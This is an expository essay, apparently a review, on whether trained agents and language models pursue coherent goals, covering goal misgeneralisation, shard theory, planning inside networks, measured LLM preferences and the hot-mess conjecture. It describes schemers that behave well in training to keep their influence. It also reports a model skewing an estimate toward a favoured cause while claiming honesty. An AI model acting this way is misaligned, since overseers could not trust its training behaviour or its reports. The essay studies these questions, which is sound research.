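The reward only affects the size of the adjustment, so the network doesn't have to represent the reward or pursue it. The AI safety researcher Alex Turner made this point in his 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target*. The reward strengthens whatever made the robot go right, whether that was a tendency to approach the cheese it saw there or a habit of going right. The robot might get more reward by tampering with the reward counter, but if it never tries this during training, the reward never strengthens that behaviour.

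Turner's argument doesn't rule out agents that want reward. An agent that understood its training could choose actions because it expected them to be rewarded, and the rewards would then strengthen that way of choosing too.

Many algorithms also train the network to estimate how much reward is still to come. This value output evaluates states because engineers designed it to. But the network usually chooses its actions through a separate output that doesn't use the estimate, so a value output doesn't show that evaluation guides the network's choices.

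### Competent pursuit of the wrong outcome

In the video game CoinRun, an agent runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agents often ran past it to the end of the level, avoiding obstacles as skilfully as before. The researchers called this goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue an outcome its designers didn't intend.

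In CoinRun's training levels, "get the coin" and "reach the end" both earn full reward, so the rewards can't favour either goal. An agent that always runs to the end may still rank outcomes as consistently as one that always fetches the coin. CoinRun is therefore evidence about which goals training produces, but it provides little evidence about whether agents pursue those goals consistently.

A maze network from a project that Turner supervised is more informative about consistency, because it pursues two goals. During training, the cheese it had to find was always in the five-by-five region at the top right. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) put the cheese anywhere in the maze. In about 5,000 mazes where the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverged, the network reached the cheese 71.4% of the time and often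 headed for the corner otherwise. The researchers could predict with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese, using three distances in each maze.

An agent can switch between goals and still be consistent. If the cheese and the corner each had a fixed value and each step subtracted from the total, a consistent agent would also fetch nearby cheese and ignore distant cheese. But Mini and colleagues found that the straight-line distance from the fork to the cheese helped predict the network's choice even when they controlled for walking distance. An agent that weighed the cheese against the walk should ignore straight-line distance, because cheese two squares away can be a long walk if it is behind a wall. An observer could describe the network's choices as consistent only by counting straight-line distance as part of the outcome.

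About halfway through the network, the researchers found 11 channels that track the cheese. Each channel is a grid of activations laid out like the maze. The researchers replaced these channels' activations with those from another maze. If the cheese was in a different place in that maze, the network's most likely move at the fork changed in 40% of cases, compared with 11% if the cheese was in the same place. Setting just one of 32,768 activations to a high value often sent the network toward the matching part of the maze.

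The researchers could also weaken the network's tendency to go to the cheese by subtracting one pattern of activations, and strengthen its tendency to go to the corner by adding another. The two changes did not interfere when made together. We would expect this if the cheese and the corner influenced the network separately, although a single comparison that took both as inputs might produce the same results. Moving the real cheese redirected the network better than any of the edits, so the 11 channels are only part of the mechanism.

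### Shards and strong coherence

Turner and Quintin Pope's shard theory describes trained agents in general as having many influences like these. Each reward strengthens the tendencies that led to it, mostly in situations like the one where the agent earned it. Over time, the agent acquires "shards", each of which steers it toward something in some contexts and has little effect in others. On this view, an agent's values are its shards, and they needn't add up to one ranking of world states.

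The pseudonymous writer DragonGod goes further in *Contra “Strong Coherence”* (2023), arguing that strong coherence may be unnatural for intelligent systems. A strongly coherent system acts approximately as if it were maximising the expected value of a single fixed utility function over states. DragonGod argues that people and other animals don't fit this description. In DragonGod's account, evolution gave mammals values such as fear, play and friendship, which helped their ancestors reproduce but now matter to mammals for their own sake.

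This second observation is weaker evidence than DragonGod suggests. Like the CoinRun result, it shows that selection can produce values that differ from what it selects for, but a mammal could still rank friendship, play and safety consistently.

DragonGod also argues that an agent with changeable values wouldn't want to become strongly coherent, because it would lose most of what it cares about. DragonGod would refuse a pill that turned whoever took it into a maximiser of one simple utility function. DragonGod calls all of this low-confidence speculation and asks for experiments on which training environments select for coherence, and how strongly.

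One commenter accepts that values depend on context but expects shards to interfere with each other less over time. The agent would resolve the conflicts it cared about most, without adopting one utility function for everything. DragonGod quotes Turner making a similar point: somebody who cares about dogs and diamonds may value both on a common scale to avoid wasting resources that could get more of both, but needn't use that scale in every situation.

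Another commenter predicts that a sufficiently capable system will reform itself, much as Grace describes, by refining its competing influences into something like a utility function. DragonGod objects that this prediction assumes its conclusion. As with goals that change over time, the system would also gain from the change only where its influences conflict.

A third reply is that an agent that refused the pill might still build a maximiser. The maximiser's designers could put any mind inside a loop that proposes plans, scores them and carries out the best one. DragonGod answers that nobody knows how to design a capable system of this kind directly, because such systems come only from training. But engineers have built such loops around trained networks for chess, where the rules define what counts as winning.

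### Which motivations survive training

Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris offered a more general way to think about these possibilities in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025). Their starting point is that training acts on motivations only through behaviour. A motivation gains influence if the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen that motivation. They discuss three kinds of AI that could do very well under this kind of selection:

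- A fitness-seeker wants reward, or something closely tied to being selected.
- A schemer wants something else in the long run and behaves well in training to keep its influence.
- A kludge has a mixture of narrower motivations that together produce highly rewarded behaviour.

If all three behave identically in training, they receive the same rewards. Predicting which one will emerge requires other considerations, such as how simple each is and how easily training can find it.

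A fitness-seeker or a schemer would probably need a fairly consistent evaluator, because it has to judge many plans by how well they serve one aim. A kludge of separate motivations does not need one. In the maze network's training levels, for instance, attractions to cheese and to the corner together earned as much reward as a single goal would have. Selection would favour a consistent evaluator only on tasks where the kludge's motivations conflicted often enough to lower its reward, or where the situations were too varied for those motivations to cover.

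### Plans in a Sokoban network

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four targets. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues introduced DRC, a type of network that plays the game well without a built-in model of the game or planning procedure. It solves more levels when it has time to compute before moving, which suggested that it plans, but the evidence came only from its behaviour.

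Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans inside a network of this type. They trained simple classifiers, called probes, to predict from its activations which way it would next push a box off each square. The predicted pushes formed routes from the boxes to the targets. These routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked.

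To test whether the plans control behaviour, the researchers built 200 levels where the agent could walk a short or a long route, and 200 where it could push a box along a short or a long route. The agent normally took the short route. The researchers then added the probes' pattern for "never" to the squares along the short route, and the pattern for the correct direction at the start of the long one. The table gives the share of levels that the agent then solved by the long route.

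| Change to the final layer | Patterns from the probes | Random patterns |
|---|---|---|
| Agent's own route | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| Route of a box | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The effect on boxes was much weaker in the first layer, at 56.2% compared with 31.5% for random patterns.

Bush and colleagues also tested copies of the network from the first 50 million steps of training. The network began to benefit reliably from extra time only once the probes could decode its plans accurately. This is good evidence that reinforcement learning produced the planning, though the experiment didn't test how consistently the network evaluates the results of its plans.

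Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, worked out much of how such a network plans. They found 59 channels that store its future moves. Erasing the information these channels carried over from the previous step cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Erasing it from a random 37 of them cut the share by 41.3%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels. Positive activation spreads from boxes and targets along possible routes, while negative activation spreads back from obstacles along blocked routes. When two routes compete, the one with stronger activation suppresses the other.

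Taufeeque and colleagues compare these activations to a value function, because they determine which route the network prefers. They therefore call the network a mesa-optimiser, meaning a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. But the network's values don't match its training reward, which falls by 0.1 with every step, because a longer route doesn't get a lower activation. The network usually takes the shorter route only because that route connects a box to a target first. The researchers used this to make it take the longer of two routes.

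A utility function with a small penalty per step would describe the network's usual choices well, even though the researchers found no mechanism inside it that adds up the steps. The network does have a crude evaluator, which distinguishes routes that reach a target from routes that hit a wall, but the comparison of route lengths depends on timing.

Later work suggests that memory helps networks with this kind of planning. In *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026), the best Sokoban network that carried information from one step to the next had four layers and outperformed the best network without such memory, which had eight.

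### A chess network that ignores its own solution

Leela Chess Zero is a chess engine that combines a neural network with a search through possible moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) removed the search to see whether the network looks ahead by itself. They used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved but a weaker one didn't. They replaced the network's activations at one square with those from a slightly altered board, and measured how much this reduced the log odds of the winning move.

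The square where the player's piece would land after the opponent's reply mattered unusually much. Changing it reduced the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50% to 13%. Excluding the altered square and the destination of the first move, the most important other square had an average effect of 0.55. A probe could identify the future landing square with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for an untrained network.

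The network had learned to imitate the results of earlier searches, so its look-ahead isn't a direct product of reinforcement learning. The 2024 study left open whether the network compares different lines of play. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, studied 609 positions where two first moves were about equally good. Disturbing a later move in one line often made the network favour the first move of the other, which suggests it compares them. Cruz also found weak traces of moves up to the seventh, counting both players' moves, but couldn't rule out sophisticated pattern matching.

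Even when the network looks ahead correctly, it may not play the move it finds. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, calculated which move the network would play if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 difficult puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the winning move but the final output didn't. The network solved another 23,601 puzzles that passed the same difficulty filters. The winning line usually involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the failures the network played a quiet move instead.

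The researchers suspected that the last layers bias the network toward safe play. When they shifted the activations so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 71.7% of these puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change led the network to solve 519 that it had previously failed and fail 129 that it had previously solved.

This network also has a value output, which estimates the chance of winning from a position. In 97.0% of the failures, the value output rated the position after the correct move higher than the position after the move that the action output chose.

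The training objective doesn't explain the mistake. Sandmann and colleagues ran the search that produces the training examples, and it put an average of 93.1% of its weight on the correct move. They think these positions most likely never came up in training. Caution is sensible in ordinary games, and training can't correct an error in positions it doesn't include. This fits Bales's point that an agent has reason to remove only the inconsistencies that actually leave it worse off.

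With enough search, the full engine finds these moves because it visits the resulting positions and compares them using the value output. In this case, a loop that engineers built around the network applies the evaluator consistently.

### Scoring a whole policy

To test whether training makes agents more coherent, researchers also need a score for a whole policy. Richard Ngo and a co-author proposed one in *Measuring Coherence of Policies in Toy Environments* (2024). It compares the probability that a policy is optimal for a randomly drawn reward function with the probability of drawing that policy at random.

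For example, suppose that every day Anna can stay where she is or move to either of her other two destinations. With three choices in each of three places, she has 3³ = 27 possible policies. If each place has a random value, the best policy is to go to the most valuable place and stay there. "Always go to the beach" is best for a third of all draws, so its score is

(1/3) / (1/27) = 9.

Going round in a circle is never best and scores 0. But if the random rewards are assigned to individual moves instead of places, and only the next move counts, every policy is equally likely to be best and all 27 score 1. The score therefore depends on what we assume the agent can value, as in the theorem about final states.

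Maximum-entropy goal-directedness, which Matt MacDermott and colleagues introduced in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024), starts from a particular utility function. It considers imaginary agents that choose better options more often, with varying degrees of reliability. The score is how much better the best-fitting of these agents predicts the real agent's choices than random guessing does. If a real agent chooses the better of two options 80% of the time, its score is

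0.8 × log₂(0.8/0.5) + 0.2 × log₂(0.2/0.5) = 0.28 bits.

An agent that always chose the better option would score 1 bit, and one that chose it half the time would score 0. If Ben goes to the beach on half of all days and to the forest on the rest, depending on his mood, he scores 0 for any fixed ranking of the two, but 1 bit if the utility function takes his mood into account.

The score also depends on where researchers test the agent. In CoinRun's training levels, the coin is at the end, so an agent that runs to the end scores the same for "get the coin" as for "reach the end". The two scores differ only in levels where researchers have moved the coin.

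## Preferences measured in large language models

Researchers can ask a language model which outcomes it prefers instead of inferring its preferences from actions such as its route through a maze. For example, they can ask whether it would rather see poverty fall or biologists discover a new species, then check thousands of such answers for consistency. But language models first learn to predict text written by people, who often write about what they want. A model may therefore represent how people evaluate outcomes without evaluating any outcomes itself.

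### Learning from people who have goals

Suppose a model trains on a hundred letters in which Anna explains where she drove and why. To predict her next letter, it has to complete sentences such as "the bridge was shut, so I went to the". Its completions will fit Anna's utility function, although its training score never depends on where she ends up. If the model also trained on Ben's letters, it would learn to give Ben's answers in letters that Ben signs.

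In an online debate about expected utility maximisers, one participant used this kind of imitation to explain why language models are so capable. People choose actions for their consequences and write down what works, and the models learn from what they write. On this view, imitation can produce a system as good as the best person in every field, but a system that goes far beyond people must itself choose actions for their consequences. Another participant objected that models of the same type learn to predict protein sequences, which nobody wrote. A third replied that evolution produced those sequences by keeping the proteins that worked. The original poster expected prediction alone to take models well past human ability, because predicting such a large and varied body of text requires general intelligence.

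All of these positions allow that the model itself may never have chosen anything for its consequences. One participant compared such a model to an agent that looks up the best action in a table listing the expected utility of every action in a small world. The agent maximises expected utility, but only the person who made the table had to think about consequences, as Anna's sister did when she wrote her card.

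However, a language model can't just store a table, because it has to complete sentences that nobody has written before. To predict what Anna would think of a place she has never mentioned, it probably needs to represent something like her values. Imitation could therefore produce an evaluator inside the network, but the network would use it to predict Anna, and could contain others for everyone else whose writing it has learned to predict.

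### Five hundred outcomes

*Utility Engineering*, by Mazeika and colleagues, measured the preferences of 18 open-source and 5 proprietary language models. The researchers wrote short descriptions of 500 outcomes, ranging from an asteroid devastating the Earth to the model receiving a kayak or becoming a fry cook at McDonald's. Each question described two outcomes, asked which state of the world the model would prefer, and allowed only the answers "A" and "B". The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. Since 500 outcomes form 124,750 pairs, an algorithm selected the most informative ones, mainly pairs that seemed close in value.

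Models don't always give the same answer to the same question, so the researchers fitted a random utility model. It assigns each outcome x an average utility μx and a spread σx. Each answer then works like a comparison between two random draws, one from each outcome's bell curve, which gives

P(x over y) = Φ((μx − μy) / √(σx² + σy²)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Suppose a fall in poverty has an average utility of 1 and a spread of 0.6, and a new species has an average of 0.4 and a spread of 0.8. The language model should choose the fall in poverty with probability

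Φ((1 − 0.4) / √(0.36 + 0.64)) = Φ(0.6) = 0.73.

If the kayak has an average of −0.2 and a spread of 0.6, the model should choose the new species over it 73% of the time and the fall in poverty over it 92% of the time.

The outcome with the higher average should win more than half the time, whatever the spreads are. So no set of utilities can reproduce majority preferences that form a cycle, and utilities would be a poor fit for a language model with many such cycles.

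Utility functions fitted the choices of larger models better. The chance that a model's preferences among three sampled outcomes formed a cycle (preferring A to B, B to C and C to A) fell below 1% for the largest models, whereas random answers would form one 25% of the time. The fitted utilities also predicted new choices more accurately as models grew. These results are good evidence that a utility function can describe the larger models' answers, at least for models available in 2024.

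Mazeika and colleagues also found that larger models had more confident preferences, which they interpret as increasing completeness. This interpretation is less convincing, because the format forced every model to choose and the completeness axiom allows indifference.

The researchers also looked for utilities inside the models. They trained probes to predict the average and spread of an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read the outcome's description. In larger models, the probes' predictions nearly matched the utilities fitted directly to the answers. But probes might do as well on a network that had only learned how people feel about these outcomes. The evidence from the Sokoban network is stronger, because changing its activations changed the route it took.

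### Gambles and delays

To test for expected utility, Mazeika and colleagues also measured utilities for gambles, such as an even chance of $100 or nothing. If $100 has a utility of 0.5 and nothing has a utility of −0.3, the gamble's utility should be

0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × (−0.3) = 0.1.

The average difference between the measured and expected values shrank as models grew. It also shrank for uncertain events without stated odds, such as a Democrat winning the 2028 US presidential election. The utility of that event should equal the average utility of the possible Democratic winners, weighted by their chances. For such events, the difference correlated at −0.68 with scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge.

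A low average error doesn't rule out the Allais pattern, which appears only in particular pairs of gambles. In another respect, the test is stricter than the axioms, because the fitted utilities depend on how reliably the model chooses one outcome over another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't require this reliability to match the utilities that explain the model's choices between gambles.

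When events have no stated odds, the same choice can also fit many combinations of beliefs and goals. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) therefore ask a model for its probabilities as well as its decisions, then calculate which losses would best explain those decisions given the probabilities.

Models behave less like consistent evaluators when they choose between money now and money later. *Utility Engineering* offered models $1,000 now or another sum after a delay of up to 60 months. The choices of OpenAI's GPT-4o closely followed a hyperbolic curve, which divides the value of a sum that arrives after n months by 1 + kn, for some constant k. Larger models generally fitted this curve better than smaller ones.

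Hyperbolic discounting can make an agent reverse its plans. Suppose k is 0.1, and the agent can have $1,000 at one date or $1,150 two months later:

| When the $1,000 arrives | Value now of $1,000 | Value now of $1,150 | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | $1,000 | 1,150/1.2 = $958 | $1,000 |
| In a year | 1,000/2.2 = $455 | 1,150/2.4 = $479 | $1,150 |

An agent that discounts hyperbolically can plan to wait for a larger, later sum, then change its mind once the smaller sum is available immediately. An agent that discounted by a fixed percentage each month would never do this. The experiment always included an immediate payment, so it didn't test whether models reverse their plans. People also tend to discount hyperbolically, so imitation would explain the result more naturally than a pressure toward consistency.

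### Order, wording and the option to abstain

Some answers depend on the order of the options. When Mazeika and colleagues offered GPT-4o a choice between $3,000 and a car, it picked "A" whichever option came first. It always chose the money when the amount was $10,000 and the car when it was $1,000. They conclude that GPT-4o expresses indifference by always picking "A" when it has to choose. In support, they show that averaging over both orders makes the fitted utilities more accurate for a wide range of models.

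Indifference explains the GPT-4o example well, but the model might have a preferential gap instead. A small increase in the sum, to $3,100 for example, would decide an indifferent model's choice but might not be enough if the model had a preferential gap. The three sums in the example are too far apart to distinguish the two.

For small models, an order effect may just mean that the model can't handle the question. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.2 3B, a small model from Meta, always chose the first option, whereas GPT-4o showed little or no order bias. *Utility Engineering* also lists Llama 3.2 3B among its models. If a model always picks the first option, averaging over both orders makes it look indifferent between any two outcomes. Some of the apparent growth in coherence as models get larger may therefore reflect a better ability to answer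 two-option questions.

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether wording mattered for GPT-4o and its smaller version, GPT-4o mini. They repeated the questions in seven languages, with typing errors, with different phrasing, with relabelled options, and after long passages of software code. The rankings remained highly correlated across these versions, so they don't depend on one particular prompt.

These checks kept the meaning of the question the same. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) changed the circumstances of a purchase and found much larger effects. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose a premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure rather than practical use. Calling the purchase a special treat instead of a normal one raised the premium choice rate by 248%, and paying with a gift card instead of a checking account raised it by 36%.

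A consistent shopper can value a treat differently from an everyday purchase, so the larger effect isn't necessarily inconsistent. If she cares only about what she ends up with, the gift card is harder to explain, unless she can spend it on fewer kinds of things than the money in her account.

Forced choices can also hide how often a model has no clear preference. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, asked 24 models to compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Depending on the model, between 48.2% and 100% of the answers were neutral. They then compared each model's stated ranking of the values with the ranking implied by its choices in 3,000 moral dilemmas. For the largest Llama 3.1 model, the correlation rose from about 0.2 to about 0.7 when the model could give neutral answers about the values but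 still had to choose in the dilemmas. For many models, the correlation fell to around zero or below when they could give neutral answers in both.

The format also affected whether more capable models were more consistent. The table shows how strongly capability correlated with the agreement between stated values and choices across the 16 models that had a score on a general capability index.

| Comparing values | Choosing in dilemmas | Correlation with capability |
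|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | −0.20 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | 0.58 |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | −0.04 |

Only the middle correlation was statistically significant. The neutral answers show that researchers can create a complete ranking by accepting only answers that choose one value over the other. They don't show that models have gaps in their preferences between specific outcomes, because "depends" is often a sensible answer to whether truthfulness matters more than privacy, and an agent can rank every world state without ranking abstract values.

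### One network, many rankings

As models grew, their utilities also became more alike. Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models were trained on much of the same text. Pressure toward consistency alone wouldn't explain the agreement, because agents with different rankings can each be consistent. Shared text could explain both the agreement and at least some of the consistency.

The researchers argue that the preferences have too much structure to be just a collection of biases copied from text. For instance, models valued situations partly for what they lead to. The researchers described 20 pairs of starting situations, each of which could lead to a good or a bad result. If only the results matter, a situation that leads to the good result 70% of the time should have a utility of 0.7, on a scale where the bad result is 0 and the good one is 1. Larger models came closer to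 this pattern. The fit was much worse when the researchers used unrealistic probabilities, such as hard work making a promotion less likely.

This shows that the answers reflect how the world works. But people also value hard work partly because it leads to promotions, and they write accordingly, so a model that imitates their writing well would have learned the same structure.

The clearest evidence of imitation comes from an experiment in which researchers told a Llama model which politician it was before asking it to choose. The model's utilities as Bernie Sanders and as Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez had a correlation of 0.98, but its utilities as Sanders and as Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The same network can therefore produce almost unrelated rankings depending on a name in the prompt.

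Further training can also replace a model's usual ranking. Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to answer 10,196 questions as a simulated citizens' assembly would. On new questions, its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. It learned this ranking by matching answers, without having to plan.

Prompts don't always change preferences so easily. When Mahajan and colleagues put a model's own stated ranking of values into its instructions, its choices in the dilemmas often matched that ranking less closely than before. By contrast, when *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* gave Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro the role of a student on a budget, the model chose on price alone. Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) report that in simple games about dividing money, hiding the social context shifted models toward maximising their own payoff, while personas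 had less effect.

### Whether the preferences affect what models do

A measured preference matters more if it predicts behaviour in other situations. *Utility Engineering* partly tested this with open-ended questions, such as which painting a model would save from a burning museum. The largest models named the outcome with the highest measured utility more than 60% of the time. But these questions were still hypothetical, so the models only had to say what they would choose.

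Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*, tested five leading models from two companies. They asked each model to choose between 72 possible donation recipients, two at a time, and to rank 36 of them directly. The rankings derived from the pairwise choices had correlations of 0.91 to 0.92 with the direct rankings.

The models' preferences closely predicted their advice. When a user asked which of two recipients to support, the models' recommendations correlated with their preferences at 0.94 to 0.98. When the models divided an imaginary $100,000, the correlations were 0.80 to 0.91. Models also refused more often to give advice about recipients they preferred less. However, asking for advice about a donation is almost the same as asking for a preference. The prompt also described the decision as subjective, which may have led the models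 to use their own preferences.

The preferences predicted performance less well. The researchers gave the models reading-comprehension questions and told them that correct answers would win money for a particular recipient. Two models were slightly more accurate when they preferred the recipient, one showed a weak effect in the opposite direction, and two showed no clear effect. The researchers found no effect of preferences on more complex tasks that required the models to act over several steps.

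Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, looked for such an effect in writing. They measured the preferences of seven models about saving people of different religions and nationalities, saving animals, and adopting political policies. Utilities fitted to these preferences predicted 94.4% of new choices. Some of these choices were probably easy, since models prefer to save more lives, according to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, an online post about the study.

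The seven models then wrote essays, grant summaries, reports on technical failures and translations for an imaginary competition. For each task, a model wrote two versions. Before writing one, it read that if it won, a sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked highly, and before writing the other, it read that the sponsor would fund an outcome it ranked low. Three AI judges compared the versions without knowing which was which. The researchers compared other instructions in the same way.

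| First version | Second version | First version wins, excluding ties |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome the model ranks high | Outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urged to make an effort | Not urged | 76.8% |
| Told it is "world-class" | Told it is "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% |

The high-ranked outcomes made no reliable difference to how well the models wrote their essays, even when the gap in utility was large. The models could have written better, because urging them to make an effort helped. Letting them reason before writing didn't change the result.

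A reader of *Do LLMs Have Desires?* objected that an essay task with human lives at stake is hard to make realistic. The reply was that more explicit prompts would reveal what the researchers wanted, which also changes how models behave. The experiment also can't rule out that a model ranks outcomes but works to the same standard for all of them, as a professional translator may strongly prefer one client's cause to another's and still translate equally well for both. The result counts against the idea that these preferences motivate better work, but it leaves open whether they affect other decisions. Harmful outcomes did lower writing quality, perhaps because developers train models to avoid helping with them.

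Preferences seem to influence some answers that are hard to check. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that a bet would send money to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a threshold, and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. In one example with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, the good cause would get the money if the estimate was no more than 40 million. In the summary of the model's reasoning, its estimate fell from 54 million to 36 million, while it repeatedly claimed to be giving its honest best guess.

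In the giraffe test, the researchers infer the model's moral preference from the same behaviour that the preference should explain. Another of their tests avoids this problem. They asked models how much they liked various leisure activities and, in separate conversations, told the models to choose at random between two activities for a user who couldn't decide. In the GPT and Gemini models and some Claude models, the supposedly random choices correlated with the stated preferences. The researchers also report an exploratory experiment in which models put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient. They note that many of the biases are small and that models may not pursue the same values in other settings.

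These findings are compatible with Zhou and Ackerman's. A model can change an estimate slightly without extra effort, but writing a better essay requires changing the whole text. Preferences may therefore affect close decisions without giving a model a goal that directs all of its work.

A model's stated preferences may not match its choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) compared models' answers to standard preference questions with their choices in strategic games. The answers implied more concern for a partner's payoff and for the environment than the choices did. Concern about inequality was close to zero in both. Cook and colleagues, by contrast, report that most models favour equal splits and are more averse to inequality than people in similar experiments. A utility function that describes a model's preferences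 in one setting may not describe them in another, unless outcomes are defined to include the setting.

### What growth with scale can show about selection

The larger models in *Utility Engineering* were more consistent, but the models also differed in ways other than size. They came from several companies, which train on different text and use different methods to turn a text predictor into an assistant. A correlation across 23 models can't show which of these differences made the answers more consistent.

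Larger models also predict text better. If nearly everyone who writes about poverty would rather see it fall than own a kayak, a model that predicts their writing better will give more consistent answers. Where people disagree, imitating them could make a model's answers less consistent. A model that answered one question like Bernie Sanders and the next like Donald Trump would often contradict itself. Training an assistant to keep one character would prevent some of these contradictions, even if it didn't make the model better at planning.

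Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same questions to versions of one model saved at different stages of training. If the model's preferences were already consistent when it had only learned to predict text, later rewards for completing tasks couldn't have caused the consistency. If they became consistent only during assistant training, researchers would still need to compare training on long tasks with training that only taught the model how to answer.

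In *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, the economists Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026) think that selection for economic value will make AI systems more coherent. They also point out that an AI's preferences usually depend on its instructions, such as an order to make a million dollars. A commercial assistant may therefore need to rank outcomes consistently during a task and then rank them differently for the next user.

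## Whether more capable models act more consistently on long tasks

A language model can rank outcomes consistently when researchers ask about them and still act erratically when it works on its own for hours. If selection for capability removes wasted effort, more capable models should waste less effort on long tasks. The AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein has conjectured instead that behaviour becomes less consistent as intelligence grows.

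### The hot-mess conjecture

Sohl-Dickstein (2023) calls this the hot mess theory of intelligence. He writes that people seem to be the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. When language models misbehave, they rarely seem to be pursuing some other clear goal. He also argues that having to act only in pursuit of one goal severely constrains a system, and that this constraint should become harder to meet as the system becomes more complex.

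He tested the idea by surveying 14 scientists he knew, none of whom knew the hypothesis. Four of them drew up a list of 60 AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and organisations. Five ranked the list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by coherence. (One person both helped make the list and ranked it.) Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, the entries ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

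The survey measures the opinions of a small group of similar people, and Sohl-Dickstein presents it as a pilot. His raters largely agreed about intelligence but differed widely about coherence. The coherence question covered both how well a single fixed utility function explains an entity's behaviour and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. A commenter on *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a critique of later work on the same idea, points out that an entity can do well on one of these and badly on the other. Anything with one simple aim does well on the first, while a person with many unrelated interests does badly on it even if she pursues each of them efficiently. Sohl-Dickstein suggests that crows may be as coherent as sea anemones, and that we just understand fewer of a crow's actions.

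The raters also considered living creatures more coherent than AI models of similar intelligence. Sohl-Dickstein guesses that evolution keeps an increase in intelligence only if the animal uses it to raise its fitness. Selection would then be favouring consistency, although he warns that evolution doesn't always do so. It is also hard to say what it means for a crow and a language model to be equally intelligent.

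Even if the conjecture is true, a less coherent agent may get more of what it wants. In *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, Sohl-Dickstein treats effectiveness as roughly an agent's total ability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. An agent with an ability of 10 that applies 90% of it has an effectiveness of 9, and one with an ability of 30 that applies 60% has an effectiveness of 18. According to a reply to the essay, training and the market select for effectiveness, not for intelligence alone. This creates some pressure toward coherence, but an agent can also become more effective by becoming more able.

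### Two ways to be wrong

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), with Sohl-Dickstein among them, replaced opinions with measurements. They ran AI models many times on the same task and divided the error into two parts:

mean squared error = bias² + variance

The bias is the average error. The variance is the average squared distance of the runs from their own average. Suppose three robots should each stop at a line, and each makes ten attempts.

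| Stops, in metres past the line | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error | Variance share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten at +1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0% |
| Five at +1, five at −1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 100% |
| Eight at +1, two at −1 | 0.36 | 0.64 | 1 | 64% |

The variance share is the variance divided by the total error. All three robots have the same total error. The last one stops too late four times out of five, yet most of its error counts as variance.

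For multiple-choice questions, Hägele and colleagues mainly used a version based on probabilities, in which a run's error is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives to the right answer. Suppose a model choosing between two options gives the right one a probability of 80% in one run and 20% in the next. Its average error is 0.92, the same as that of a model that gives the right option 40% both times. Variance makes up 24% of the first model's error and none of the second's.

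Neither part of the error shows what the robot's goal is. The robot that always stops a metre late may be aiming for that spot, or it may have a faulty distance meter, just as Levine's pizza drone has the wrong map. The robot that stops equally often on each side of the line may aim for different places on different days, or it may aim for the line every time and brake badly.

### Longer reasoning, less repeatable errors

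Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 family of open models. Newer models now outperform all of these. The tasks included difficult science questions, general-knowledge questions, 500 repairs to real software, and questions about safety, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

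The variance share was higher on questions that the models reasoned about for longer, and in the software repairs it rose with the number of actions. Models reason for longer about harder questions, so length might only be a sign of difficulty. To check this, the researchers split the runs on each question at the median length. The longer runs had a much higher variance share, although they were about as accurate as the shorter ones.

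This comparison controls for question difficulty, but it doesn't show that long reasoning makes a model erratic. On some questions, a short plausible argument may lead to only one or two of the answers, while longer arguments can lead to any of them. Longer runs would then give more varied answers because of how the question is built. A model may also reason for longer in runs where it is already uncertain.

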